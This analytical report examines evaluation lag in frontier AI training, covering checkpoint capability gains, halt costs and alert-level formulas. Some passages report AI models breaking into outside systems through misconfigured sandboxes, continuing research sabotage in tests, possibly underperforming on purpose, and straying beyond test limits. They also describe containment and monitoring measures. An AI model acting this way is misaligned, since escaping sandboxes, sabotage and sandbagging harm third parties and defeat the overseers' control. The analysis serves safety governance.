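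Ability can also rise without further training. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) describes a way to build new models from checkpoints saved during one RL run. For a DeepSeek model, the best of 19 checkpoints scored 50.83% on AIME 2024, and the new model scored 54.17%. A second family of models gained less, from 68.33% to 70.00%. Gains of this size would rarely change a safety decision, but a developer that had tested all 19 checkpoints would still have slightly underestimated how capable a model it could build from them.

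### Why trends across models don't give g

Published growth rates usually compare one finished model with the next. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI cautioned that it was unclear whether they marked a new one. At 4.7 months per doubling, task length would grow by only about 11% during a 21-day lag.

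That figure is a trend across models, not a forecast for a single training run. Successive models can differ in size, data and training method, and their release dates depend partly on business and safety decisions. The trend averages over these effects and the gaps between runs. Progress within one run may be faster or slower than the trend, and may come in bursts.

Comparing just two models can produce an alarming rate. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, commenters converted the model's score on a software-repair benchmark into a time horizon about 5.7 times that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 61 days earlier. This implied a doubling time of about 24 days, at which the time horizon would grow by 83% during a 21-day lag. One commenter cautioned that the benchmark's scores top out at an unknown level, so a time horizon calculated from them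 could be almost anything. Another replied that a jump in model size and pretraining compute should be expected to break the trend.

The 61 days are also the wrong measure, because much of the training must have happened before they began. Anthropic said in the model's system card, its published report on testing the model, that an early version was in internal use from 24 February, only 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out.

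### Results that described an older version

Mythos Preview is the clearest public example of a dangerous ability changing between checkpoints of one model. AISI tested it on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of one range, The Last Ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. It could not complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems.

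Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. If both checkpoints were equally able, a difference at least this large would turn up about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test). Reliably telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one would take roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint. The Cooling Tower result is some further evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If the older checkpoint also had 10 attempts at that range, combining the two comparisons lowers that probability to about 7%. The newer checkpoint was probably better, but it's hard to tell from these results by how much. AISI didn't say when Anthropic had saved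 either checkpoint, so the change can't be converted into points per day.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws on about fifteen hacking benchmarks and distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners on 7 April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. The April version was about seven months ahead, although its uncertainty range overlaps with GPT-5.5's. If the early checkpoint was the one that entered internal use on 24 February, the model gained about four months of typical progress in six weeks.

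The difference had confused the public debate. Sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI found that some of the evaluations they relied on had tested the early checkpoint. Other evaluations had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

METR also tested an early version during a limited period in March 2026. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% range from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added the result to its public chart on 8 May, at least 38 days after the testing. By then, Anthropic had already replaced the tested version with the stronger one that partners had received a month earlier. METR says that an evaluation typically takes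 at least one to two weeks and that publication can come much later.

The public often waits longer than the developer for evaluation results. METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Featured Research* page dates the report to 19 May, 64 days after the assessment ended. METR first wrote a private report for each company, so the companies did not have to wait for publication to learn their results.

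The problem predates 2026. OpenAI's system card for o1, published in December 2024, includes results from tests by outside organisations (OpenAI, 2024). METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint. Outside experts probed various checkpoints for weaknesses from October to early December, at different stages of training and safety work. OpenAI ran its own dangerous-capability tests on a version it called near-final.

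### Do earlier results carry over?

Developers reply that late changes to a model are small, so earlier results still apply. OpenAI said that the released o1 might score slightly differently from the version it had tested. It had also run evaluations throughout training, with a final sweep before launch. Anthropic evaluates several checkpoints to understand trends during training, and bases its final judgement on those trends and on the release candidates. The results in its Mythos Preview system card come from the final checkpoint unless noted otherwise.

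The reply fits o1 fairly well. On problems from hacking competitions for university students, o1 solved 13%, while o1-preview, an earlier release in the same series, solved 25%. On professional-level problems, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview solved 16%. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and it gave both models the same low rating for cyber risk. For METR's result, weak elicitation may have mattered more than the age of the checkpoint. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools.

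Late training can also make a model behave better. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* quotes results from a test in which models had the chance to continue an attempt to sabotage research. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, so the older result made the later version look worse than it was.

Mythos Preview's hacking results are harder to reconcile with the reply. A policy that depended on whether a model could complete both of AISI's ranges would have led to different decisions for the two checkpoints, even though they shared a name. The average gain matters less here than how close the older checkpoint was to the threshold. Ordinary progress would not change the decision if that checkpoint was far below the threshold, but even a small gain could if it was just below.

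The kind of training done during the lag also matters. A few days of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests may change its ability very little, while three more weeks of RL on difficult programming tasks could change it a great deal. A developer that wants to rely on an older result can show what training it did after saving the checkpoint and repeat at least some of the tests on the final version. If it repeats only the quick automated tests, the expert-graded results remain out of date.

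Testing the final checkpoint doesn't remove every error. Anthropic said that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It also said the model had reached the maximum score on many of the company's most objective tests, so it relied more on trends and on reports from staff who had used the model. Staff form those impressions over weeks of use, partly with earlier versions.

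## Estimating what a halt costs

A developer that halts the run doesn't have to forecast progress, because the model stays the same while the testers work. It has to estimate what the halt will cost instead:

cost of a halt = C × days halted × (1 − r) + restart cost + D × days of delay

C, the cluster cost per day, is what the developer pays for the run's chips whether or not they are working. The redeployment share, r, is the fraction of the cluster's value that the developer recovers by giving the chips other work. D, the delay cost per day, is what the developer loses, apart from compute, for each day the finished model is delayed. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 and has not published what either pause cost, so the totals below are calculated from public prices and assumptions.

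### The cluster cost per day

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do nearly all the calculations in training. Running 100,000 of them for a day takes 2.4 million GPU-hours. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, C is $7.2 million. A two-week halt would cost about $101 million, and a six-week halt about $302 million.

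The number of chips is uncertain because OpenAI has not said how many it used for RL, the stage it paused in August. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it had used the 100,000 GPUs for pretraining. Reflection AI used more chips for Beam's RL than for its pretraining, so OpenAI's number for RL could be higher or lower than 100,000.

The price depends on the type of chip. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Huang, the head of Nvidia, said Astra was trained on the company's Grace Blackwell systems. These come in racks of 72 linked GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,390 racks. The systems have two versions, the GB200 and the newer GB300. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a constantly updated table covering more than 35 cloud providers, has listed the GB200 at $6.22 per GPU-hour and the GB300 at $4.31.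 The newer version is oddly the cheaper one, which suggests that few providers were offering either.

Nvidia also sells Blackwell GPUs without the Grace processor, as the B200 and B300. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85. With these prices, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost:

| Price per GPU-hour | C (per day) | 14 days | 21 days | 42 days |
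|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (illustrative) | $7.2 million | $101 million | $151 million | $302 million |
| $4.31 (GB300, listed) | $10.3 million | $145 million | $217 million | $434 million |
| $6.22 (GB200, listed) | $14.9 million | $209 million | $313 million | $627 million |
| $9.52 (B200, implied) | $22.8 million | $320 million | $480 million | $960 million |

The highest price is more than three times the lowest, and it's hard to say which is closest to what OpenAI pays. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily GPU prices in late 2026, says prices vary with chip generation, provider, service type and contract. Its daily prices cover the B200 and B300 but neither Grace Blackwell version.

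Listed prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. GPUTable listed the H100, an older Nvidia chip, for less than 16 cents an hour. That must be an offer no developer could use to fill a cluster, because EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported in mid-October that customers of specialised AI cloud companies were paying $2.74, about 22% less than the median advertised price of $3.53. A similar discount on the GB200 would reduce its price to $4.83 and C to $11.6 million.

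The cost also depends on when the developer signed its contract. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that the price of renting a B200 had risen 120% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If GB200 prices rose as much, a developer that had fixed its price in January would pay about $2.83 instead of $6.22. Large customers that commit for years usually get lower prices than those renting by the hour, which would reduce the developer's price further.

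About $3 is therefore a reasonable guess at what a developer with an older contract pays. The GB200's $6.22 is closer to what the same chips would cost to rent now. If a developer could sublet its idle chips, or use them for work that would otherwise require renting more, leaving them idle costs it something nearer the current price, even though its own bill is smaller.

### Checking the price against the cost of ownership

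Another way to test the $3 figure is to work out what the cluster costs its owner. This illustrative estimate assumes that each GPU costs $60,000, including its share of the servers, network and building, and draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling. At that price, 100,000 GPUs cost $6 billion.

| Cost | Assumption | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $6 billion spread over six years | $2.74 million |
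| Interest | 7% a year on $6 billion | $1.15 million |
| Staff, repairs and other running costs | Fixed amount | $0.50 million |
| Electricity | 200 megawatts at $75 per megawatt-hour | $0.36 million |
| Total | | $4.75 million |

The total comes to $1.98 per GPU-hour. It rises to $2.55 if the owner expects the chips to last four years instead of six, and to $2.79 if each GPU costs $90,000 and lasts six years. A rental price of $3 would leave the owner some profit in all these cases, so it is plausible for a long contract. A price of $6.22 is about three times the $1.98 cost, which only makes sense while chips are scarce.

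Scarcity also affects depreciation. Accountants usually assume that a GPU loses value evenly over about six years. Andreessen Horowitz found that rental prices in 2026 were between 9% and 143% higher than that assumption implied, depending on the chip. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. An owner that uses standard depreciation to price a halt will therefore underestimate the value of the lost weeks.

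### Which costs continue

Most of these costs continue when training stops. The owner has already bought the chips, which keep depreciating, and still has to pay staff and interest on the debt that financed the purchase. An idle chip may wear out more slowly, but newer chips will probably have made the extra hours of use worth much less by the time the owner uses them.

Electricity is the main cost that falls during a halt, but idle GPUs still draw some power, and the network and storage keep running. If the cluster's power use fell by half, the owner in the example would save $180,000 a day, less than 4% of its daily costs.

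A developer that rents its chips may not save even the electricity. Cloud companies often sell large amounts of capacity under take-or-pay contracts, which require the customer to pay for reserved chips whether or not it uses them. Unless the contract bills electricity separately, the provider keeps the saving. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing in 2024. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* that in March 2026 the company still owned no data centres outright and bought capacity from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Its C is therefore mostly a rental bill, which a halt would hardly change.

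### Saving, reloading and restarting

A planned halt loses almost no training, because engineers can wait for the next checkpoint and stop there. In an emergency halt, they lose whatever the run has done since the last checkpoint. Reflection AI saves a checkpoint about every twenty minutes during pretraining, so an emergency halt would lose about ten minutes of training on average. On 100,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, ten minutes cost $50,000.

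Restarting takes longer. Engineers have to get the chips back from any other work, load the checkpoint onto all of them, find and replace faulty machines, and check that the model is training as it was before. Pretraining at this scale runs in lock-step, with thousands of chips waiting for the slowest data transfer, so one bad connection that would hardly matter to a small experiment can hold up the restart of the whole run. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Scales AI Training to 100,000 GPUs With New Network* explains that a single failure can stop progress, and that OpenAI designed a new network system to reduce the problem.

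Each hour of restarting on the full cluster costs $300,000 at $3 per GPU-hour and $622,000 at $6.22. If a restart takes six hours, it costs $1.8 million or $3.7 million respectively, under 2% of the cost of two idle weeks at the same price.

Few figures on restarts have been published. *Cost Stack*, from the anonymous website LLM Inference Anatomy, gives some but doesn't show how they were derived. It lists 419 failures in training Meta's Llama 3 and 178,000 wasted GPU-hours in training the earlier OPT-175B. It also gives a cost of $8,000 for an eight-hour loss on 512 GPUs, which works out to $1.95 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the same loss on 100,000 GPUs would cost about $1.6 million, close to the estimate for a six-hour restart.

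The Llama 3 figure suggests that restarts are routine. A run that has to recover from hundreds of unplanned failures already has the software and staff to do it, and a planned halt adds only one more restart. A modern cluster of 100,000 GPUs would use the 178,000 GPU-hours wasted in OPT-175B's training in under two hours, but OPT-175B trained on far fewer chips, so it lost much more time.

*Cost Stack* also claims that saving checkpoints takes up 12% to 43% of training time, but Reflection AI reported a negligible slowdown. Reflection AI was describing its own run, so its account is better evidence of what a well-designed system can do. Developers save checkpoints throughout a run whether or not they halt it, so this overhead isn't part of the cost of a halt.

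Restarting makes up a much larger share of the cost when a halt is short. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority safety alert was false. Suppose such an alert stops a run on 100,000 GPUs for one hour before staff clear it, and restarting takes six hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the false alarm costs $2.1 million, of which the restart accounts for $1.8 million. A developer that expects frequent short halts would save more by speeding up its restarts than by finding other work for the chips.

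### Finding other work for the chips

The chips don't have to sit idle. If the developer recovers half of their value by giving them other work, r is 0.5 and the compute cost of the halt falls by half. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, before restart costs:

| r | 14 days at $3 | 42 days at $3 | 14 days at $6.22 | 42 days at $6.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $101 million | $302 million | $209 million | $627 million |
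| 0.5 | $50 million | $151 million | $104 million | $314 million |
| 0.9 | $10 million | $30 million | $21 million | $63 million |

Raising r from 0 to 0.9 cuts the cost of a halt to a tenth, a larger change than the full range of rental prices produces. A developer planning for halts therefore gains more from having other work ready than from estimating C precisely.

Leading developers have plenty of other work for chips that a halt would idle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. The estimate covers one company in one year, and the split may have changed, but it suggests that researchers at a large developer could use many more chips than the main run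 leaves them.

Customers are another source of demand. In 2025 OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice because more people were using its products than it had planned for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Chips freed by a halt at such a time would save the company from paying those prices, so r could be close to 1. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said the company was so short of computing power that it had to concentrate on fewer projects and had cancelled its video product, Sora.

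The assessment uses very few of the chips. In the 17-day example, testers needed 250 slots for 64 hours. If each slot took 8 GPUs, the task runs would use 128,000 GPU-hours, about 0.3% of what the cluster provides in 17 days. Even with four times the slots, testers would occupy only 8,000 GPUs. A halt is a good time to give testers as many slots as they want, but doing so barely changes r.

Several things keep r below 1. The developer had already given these chips to the main run, so it presumably thought their next-best use was worth less. The most valuable experiments probably have chips already, so the freed chips would go to less promising ones. Extra capacity for customers is worth something only if customers are waiting for it.

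The network can also limit other uses of a cluster during a halt. A training cluster links its GPUs tightly so that they can work on one model in lockstep. Small experiments can run on it, but they waste much of the expensive network. Serving customers doesn't require all the chips to work together, but it does require connections to the outside world, which a secure research cluster may not allow.

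Security rules caused problems of this kind at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could resume. Safety and alignment work moved to more secure systems first, and in mid-August many training and testing jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move. A security concern that stops a run can therefore also stop much of the work that would have replaced it. A halt to wait for test results may leave r higher than a halt caused by a security failure, because other models and experiments can carry on.

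Scheduling takes time too, because researchers need to have jobs ready and can't plan well without knowing how long the halt will last. Suppose the cluster does nothing useful for the first three days. After that, experiments worth 80% of the rental price use 60% of the chips, customers use another 20% at full value, and the remaining 20% stay idle. The developer then recovers 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 68% of the cluster's value. Over the full 21 days, the recovered fraction r averages 0.58, and the compute cost of the halt is about $63 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

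With the same assumptions, r is zero for a halt of three days or less, 0.53 for a 14-day halt and 0.63 for a 42-day halt. If experiments on the main run's chips need another two days when the assessment ends, the developer can either cancel them and lose some of the work, or let them finish and restart the main run two days late.

If r is very high, the developer has mostly changed the order of its work, running experiments now and the main run later. By the end of the year the chips have done nearly the same jobs, so the halt wastes little compute, but the finished model still arrives late.

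### What a day of delay costs

D has no market price, so the developer has to guess how much more it would have earned with the new model and whether it could have earned the same money later.

A rough estimate can start from revenue. In early 2026 OpenAI expected to take in $30 billion that year, according to The Decoder, or about $82 million a day. Its gross margin in 2025 was 33%, meaning that it kept a third of its revenue after the direct costs of providing the service. It expected margins of 52% to 67% in later years. If a new model raises revenue by a certain percentage, each day without it costs the developer the gross profit on that extra revenue:

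| Revenue gain from the new model | D at a 33% margin | D at a 52% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |
| 20% | $5.4 million | $8.5 million |
| 50% | $13.6 million | $21.4 million |

D could therefore be well below or well above C, depending on a revenue gain that nobody knows before release. Even a moderate D can make up most of the cost of a halt, because giving the chips other work doesn't reduce it. In the 21-day example, the compute cost $63 million and a restart would add $1.8 million. If D is $5.4 million a day and the model arrives 21 days late, the delay costs $113 million, nearly two-thirds of the total of about $178 million.

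The calculation assumes that the developer never makes up the lost revenue. It might, if the new model stays on sale for as long as it would have without the halt, which depends on when a replacement arrives. Epoch AI studied OpenAI's finances for the roughly four months when GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. If the next model comes out on its original date, a 21-day delay removes about a sixth of a sales period of that length. If the next model is late as well, the developer keeps the full four months but receives all its later income three weeks late.

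Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in $6 billion across all its models in that four-month period and spent $4 billion on the computing needed to serve them. That is roughly $50 million a day in revenue, or $17 million after those computing costs but before other expenses. Delaying one model would have cost less, since customers would have kept using the older ones.

Lost customers could cost far more than late sales. Suppose a 21-day delay leads some business customers to sign with a rival, and the developer loses 1% of the following year's revenue. OpenAI expected revenue of about $62 billion in 2027. At a 52% margin, losing 1% of that would cost $322 million, or about $15 million for each day of the halt. A 1% loss would be very hard to measure, because a company's revenue can change by much more than that for other reasons.

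The cost of a halt depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Brockman recalled that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In between, the company launched ChatGPT with an older model, and it was hugely successful. The delay did little obvious harm when OpenAI had few close competitors. But Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that OpenAI released Astra.

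If several developers halt together, each loses fewer customers to the others. In August, while OpenAI was holding back some of its training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and its explanation began with the case of one developer pausing to add safety measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in August for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. Anthropic's own delay in November may have lowered D for its rivals, but it's impossible to say by how much.

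A halt can also make it more expensive for a developer to raise money from investors. OpenAI expected to spend $25 billion more than it took in during 2026. If news of a delay made raising that sum 1% more expensive, the extra cost would be $250 million, or about $12 million a day for a 21-day halt. Investors might also react well to evidence of caution, which would make this part of D smaller or even negative.

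The number of days of delay is uncertain too, because the model may not have been ready for release when training was originally due to end. Suppose safeguards need 10 more days of work after that date, and staff can do all of it during a 21-day halt. The model then comes out only 11 days late, and the delay in the example costs $59 million instead of $113 million. A halt can also delay later models by keeping researchers and chips busy for longer. New models may also help staff with their own research, so holding one back can slow unrelated work.

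D is harder to estimate than C. A developer can find C in its contract, and it can check r after a halt by looking at what the chips did, but it can never observe how much it would have earned if the model had come out on time. A range for D is therefore more useful than a single figure. If a decision changes between a D of $2 million and a D of $15 million, the developer can't settle it by calculation.

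### What the 2026 pauses may have cost

OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The closest thing to a published estimate concerns the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that outside experts put the cost of the computing OpenAI used in the investigation at between $4 million and $15 million, not including the cost of stopped training. That would pay for between half a day and two days of a 100,000-GPU cluster at $7.2 million a day.

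The August pause lasted two weeks. If it had left 100,000 GPUs completely idle, it would have cost $101 million at $3 per GPU-hour or $209 million at $6.22. The real compute cost was probably lower. OpenAI paused the RL training of its latest models intended for release and other work with its frontier models, including many jobs involving Astra, but it continued with smaller training runs, other research and its products. With an r of 0.9, the two figures would be $10 million and $21 million.

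The largest planned RL run was also on hold, and OpenAI has not said how many chips it had set aside for that run. Holding back a run that hasn't started loses no training progress and requires no restart, and the chips may still be in use for earlier work. The hold also affects D, though less obviously. OpenAI told the US government that it planned to delay Astra's release but didn't say by how long.

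The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for that long would cost $79 million at the lower price and $164 million at the higher one. The pause covered both RL training and the use of frontier models inside the company, which would have ruled out many of the experiments that could have filled the gap, so r may have been lower than in August. Some of the chips were in use, because OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and used the results to fix weaknesses.

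The new safeguards also continue to cost money after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing used to run the models it watches. If half of the 100,000 GPUs in an RL run are working through monitored tasks, the monitoring needs the equivalent of another 10,000 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, this costs $720,000 a day, or about $22 million over a 30-day RL stage. That is more than the $10 million that the August pause would have cost at an r of 0.9, and the developer pays it for every monitored run, even if it never halts one. OpenAI said that it would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers.

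## Running assessments while training continues

A developer that keeps training during an assessment avoids the cost of pausing, but has to plan for late results and possibly a rollback.

### The procedure

Engineers save checkpoints on dates the developer sets in advance and load copies onto machines outside the training run. Testers can then work without slowing the run, and a fault in their software can't damage it. Testing in 250 slots of 8 GPUs each takes 2,000 GPUs, or 2% of a 100,000-GPU cluster.

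Testers run quick automated tests on many checkpoints, perhaps one a day, and slow assessments on a few, perhaps one a fortnight. A quick test might use a sample of benchmark questions or measure how well the model predicts specialised text, such as biology papers. Testers can use the second kind before the model is good enough for the benchmarks. A sudden improvement is a reason to start a slow assessment early. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers also investigate an unexpectedly low score, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Quick tests can't replace slow assessments because, as the Forum also says, nobody can yet reliably predict what a benchmark gain means for real-world ability.

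The developer also has to keep old checkpoints long enough to return to one with a good result. Suppose it assesses a checkpoint every 14 days and each result takes 21 days. When a bad result arrives, the tested checkpoint is 21 days old and the last one with a good result is 35 days old, so the developer needs at least 35 days of checkpoints. If each is 7.7 terabytes, like Beam's, saving one a day adds up to about 270 terabytes. Keeping roughly 72 a day, as many as Reflection AI saved, would take more than 19,000 terabytes. Daily checkpoints are enough for testers to work backwards with quick tests and find roughly when a new ability appeared, so the developer may not have to discard all 35 days of training.

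While training continues, the current version of the model has not been assessed, so the developer limits what it can reach and who can use it. For a model that has shown a large jump in capability, the Frontier Model Forum describes restricting access to essential teams until safeguards and monitoring are in place. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access and cuts the whole cluster off from outside networks. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they should be isolated from.

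The copy of the model being tested also needs to be contained. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models got into real computer systems because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often try other approaches, which may take them outside the limits of the test.

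Repairs like these can lengthen the lag. Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. If a developer kept training through a two-week gap in testing, L would grow by 14 days.

Finally, the developer decides in advance what each result will lead to and who has the authority to stop the run. Once three weeks of work are at stake, staff have a strong incentive to dispute a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum says that practices vary, but that developers may choose to give such decisions to people outside the assessment team, which also shields the testers from pressure to finish the project.

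### Bielik 11B v2

Bielik 11B v2 is a Polish language model with 11 billion weights, built by the open-science project SpeakLeash and the computing centre ACK Cyfronet AGH. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team saved checkpoints at regular intervals during pretraining and ran them through Polish and English benchmarks on a separate set of machines. Training took two passes through the data, and by testing in parallel the team could spot problems without waiting for a pass to finish. Ociepa and colleagues say this saved significant computing time but give no figure.

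The team was watching for falling scores, which in its experience usually came from a problem with the training data and were rarely reversible. Continuing to train in the hope of a recovery would then waste compute, and it would be better to fix the data and restart from a checkpoint saved before the decline.

Frontier developers need the same arrangement, but this case is easier because automated benchmarks give results quickly, so the model changes little while the team waits. An assessment of a dangerous ability is meant to detect a rising score and can take weeks, so the developer has to allow for the model's progress in the meantime.

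### Deriving the alert level

Let T be the test score at the capability threshold, and let g be the number of points the score rises per day, which the developer estimates from earlier checkpoints. Let I be the number of days between assessed checkpoints, and let L be the evaluation lag.

Suppose a checkpoint saved on day t scores s. The developer saves the next one for assessment on day t + I and gets its result on day t + I + L. If the score rises steadily, the model will have reached s + g(I + L) by then. The developer can continue until the next result only if that figure is below T, so:

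alert level when testing in parallel = T − g(I + L)

If the developer halts the run for each assessment, the model doesn't improve while the testers work. After a good result it trains for another I days and stops again, so:

alert level when halting = T − gI

With T = 50, g = 0.5, I = 14 and L = 21, the alert level is 50 − 0.5 × 35 = 32.5 if training continues during assessments and 50 − 0.5 × 14 = 43 if it halts. The 10.5-point difference is the progress the model makes during one lag.

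Suppose the day-30 checkpoint scores 32, just below the parallel alert level. The result arrives on day 51 and training continues. The next result, for the day-44 checkpoint, arrives on day 65, when the model has reached 49.5. If the day-30 checkpoint had scored 34, the model would have reached 50 on day 62, three days before the next result.

An alert level of T − gL, which is 39.5 here, leaves out the interval. It catches a model that will have crossed the threshold by the time the result arrives, but not one that will cross before the next result. At that level, a developer would take no action on a day-30 score of 39, and the model would cross the threshold on day 52, 13 days before the next result.

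Because the interval is shorter than the lag, the testers have to start each assessment before they finish the previous one. The ten experts in the earlier example need 7.5 working days to grade each assessment, and there are ten working days in two weeks, so they could just about keep up. If the team could handle only one assessment at a time, the interval would have to be at least 21 days.

The table shows how the alert level changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

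| Change | Alert level in parallel | Alert level with halts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 43 |
| Assess every 7 days | 36 | 46.5 |
| Assess every 21 days | 29 | 39.5 |
| Cut the lag to 11 days | 37.5 | 43 |
| Score rises 0.9 points a day | 18.5 | 37.4 |
| Score rises 1.5 points a day | None | 29 |

In the last row, the model could gain more than 50 points before the next result, so continuing training would be unsafe even from a checkpoint that scored zero. The developer would have to test faster or halt training.

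Errors in g also matter more when testing runs in parallel with training. If g is actually 0.6 points a day instead of the estimated 0.5, the alert level should be 3.5 points lower with parallel testing, but only 1.4 points lower if training halts for tests. A cautious developer therefore uses a high estimate of g.

The alert level must also be lowered to allow for the time safeguards take to put in place and for chance variation in the measured score. If safeguards take ten days, the developer needs another 5 points of warning, which brings the parallel alert level to 27.5. For a checkpoint with a true score of 32.5 to trigger the alert 95% of the time, the developer has to set the level at about 30 if the score comes from 1,000 independent attempts, or about 25 if it comes from 100.

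Quick tests can raise the alert level by shortening the interval between measurements. Suppose a daily automated test's scores closely track those of the slow assessment. The developer could then wait to start a slow assessment until the daily test implied a score of 50 − 0.5 × (1 + 21) = 39. This works only if the two scores rise together, and the developer can't check that until it has several slow results from the same run.

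### Acting on the result

The same figures can tell the developer what to do on day 51, when it gets the score for the day-30 checkpoint.

| Score | What the developer should assume | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 32.5 | The model will stay below the threshold until the next result | Continue |
| 32.5 to 39.5 | The model will cross the threshold before the next result | Put safeguards in place before the forecast date, or halt by then |
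| 39.5 to 50 | The current model has probably crossed | Halt until safeguards are in place, or restart from the day-30 checkpoint |
| 50 or more | The tested checkpoint had crossed too | Halt until safeguards are in place, or restart from an earlier checkpoint |

A score of 36, for example, implies that the model will cross on day 58, which leaves a week to prepare.

At an illustrative $7.2 million a day for 100,000 GPUs, going back to the day-30 checkpoint discards $151 million of training, and going back 35 days to the last checkpoint with a good result discards $252 million.

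If engineers roll a model back to remove a dangerous ability and then repeat the same training on the same data, the model will probably learn the ability again. The developer could remove the data or tasks that taught it, or hold the model at the earlier checkpoint until the safeguards are ready. The developer could also store the newer checkpoint securely and return to it later, which would preserve the training but still delay the finished model. Rollbacks work better for bad habits caused by a faulty training task, because engineers can fix the task before they restart.

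### What a lower alert level costs

A lower alert level produces more false alarms. With parallel testing, a run that ends with a score between 32.5 and 50 can set off an alert even though the model never reaches the threshold. With halts, only a final score between 43 and 50 can do this. If, for illustration, a finished model were equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, up to 17.5% of runs would produce a false alarm with parallel testing, and up to 7% with halts.

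In the earlier example, a 21-day halt cost $63 million in compute, net of the value recovered by other work on the cluster. If every alert led to such a halt, false alarms in parallel testing would add about $11 million to the average cost of a run. The developer would pay much less if it first tightened access and ran an early follow-up assessment, and halted only when the forecast crossing date was close.

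With Astra, OpenAI took this kind of graded approach, restricting some work on preliminary evidence before further tests showed that the alarm was justified.

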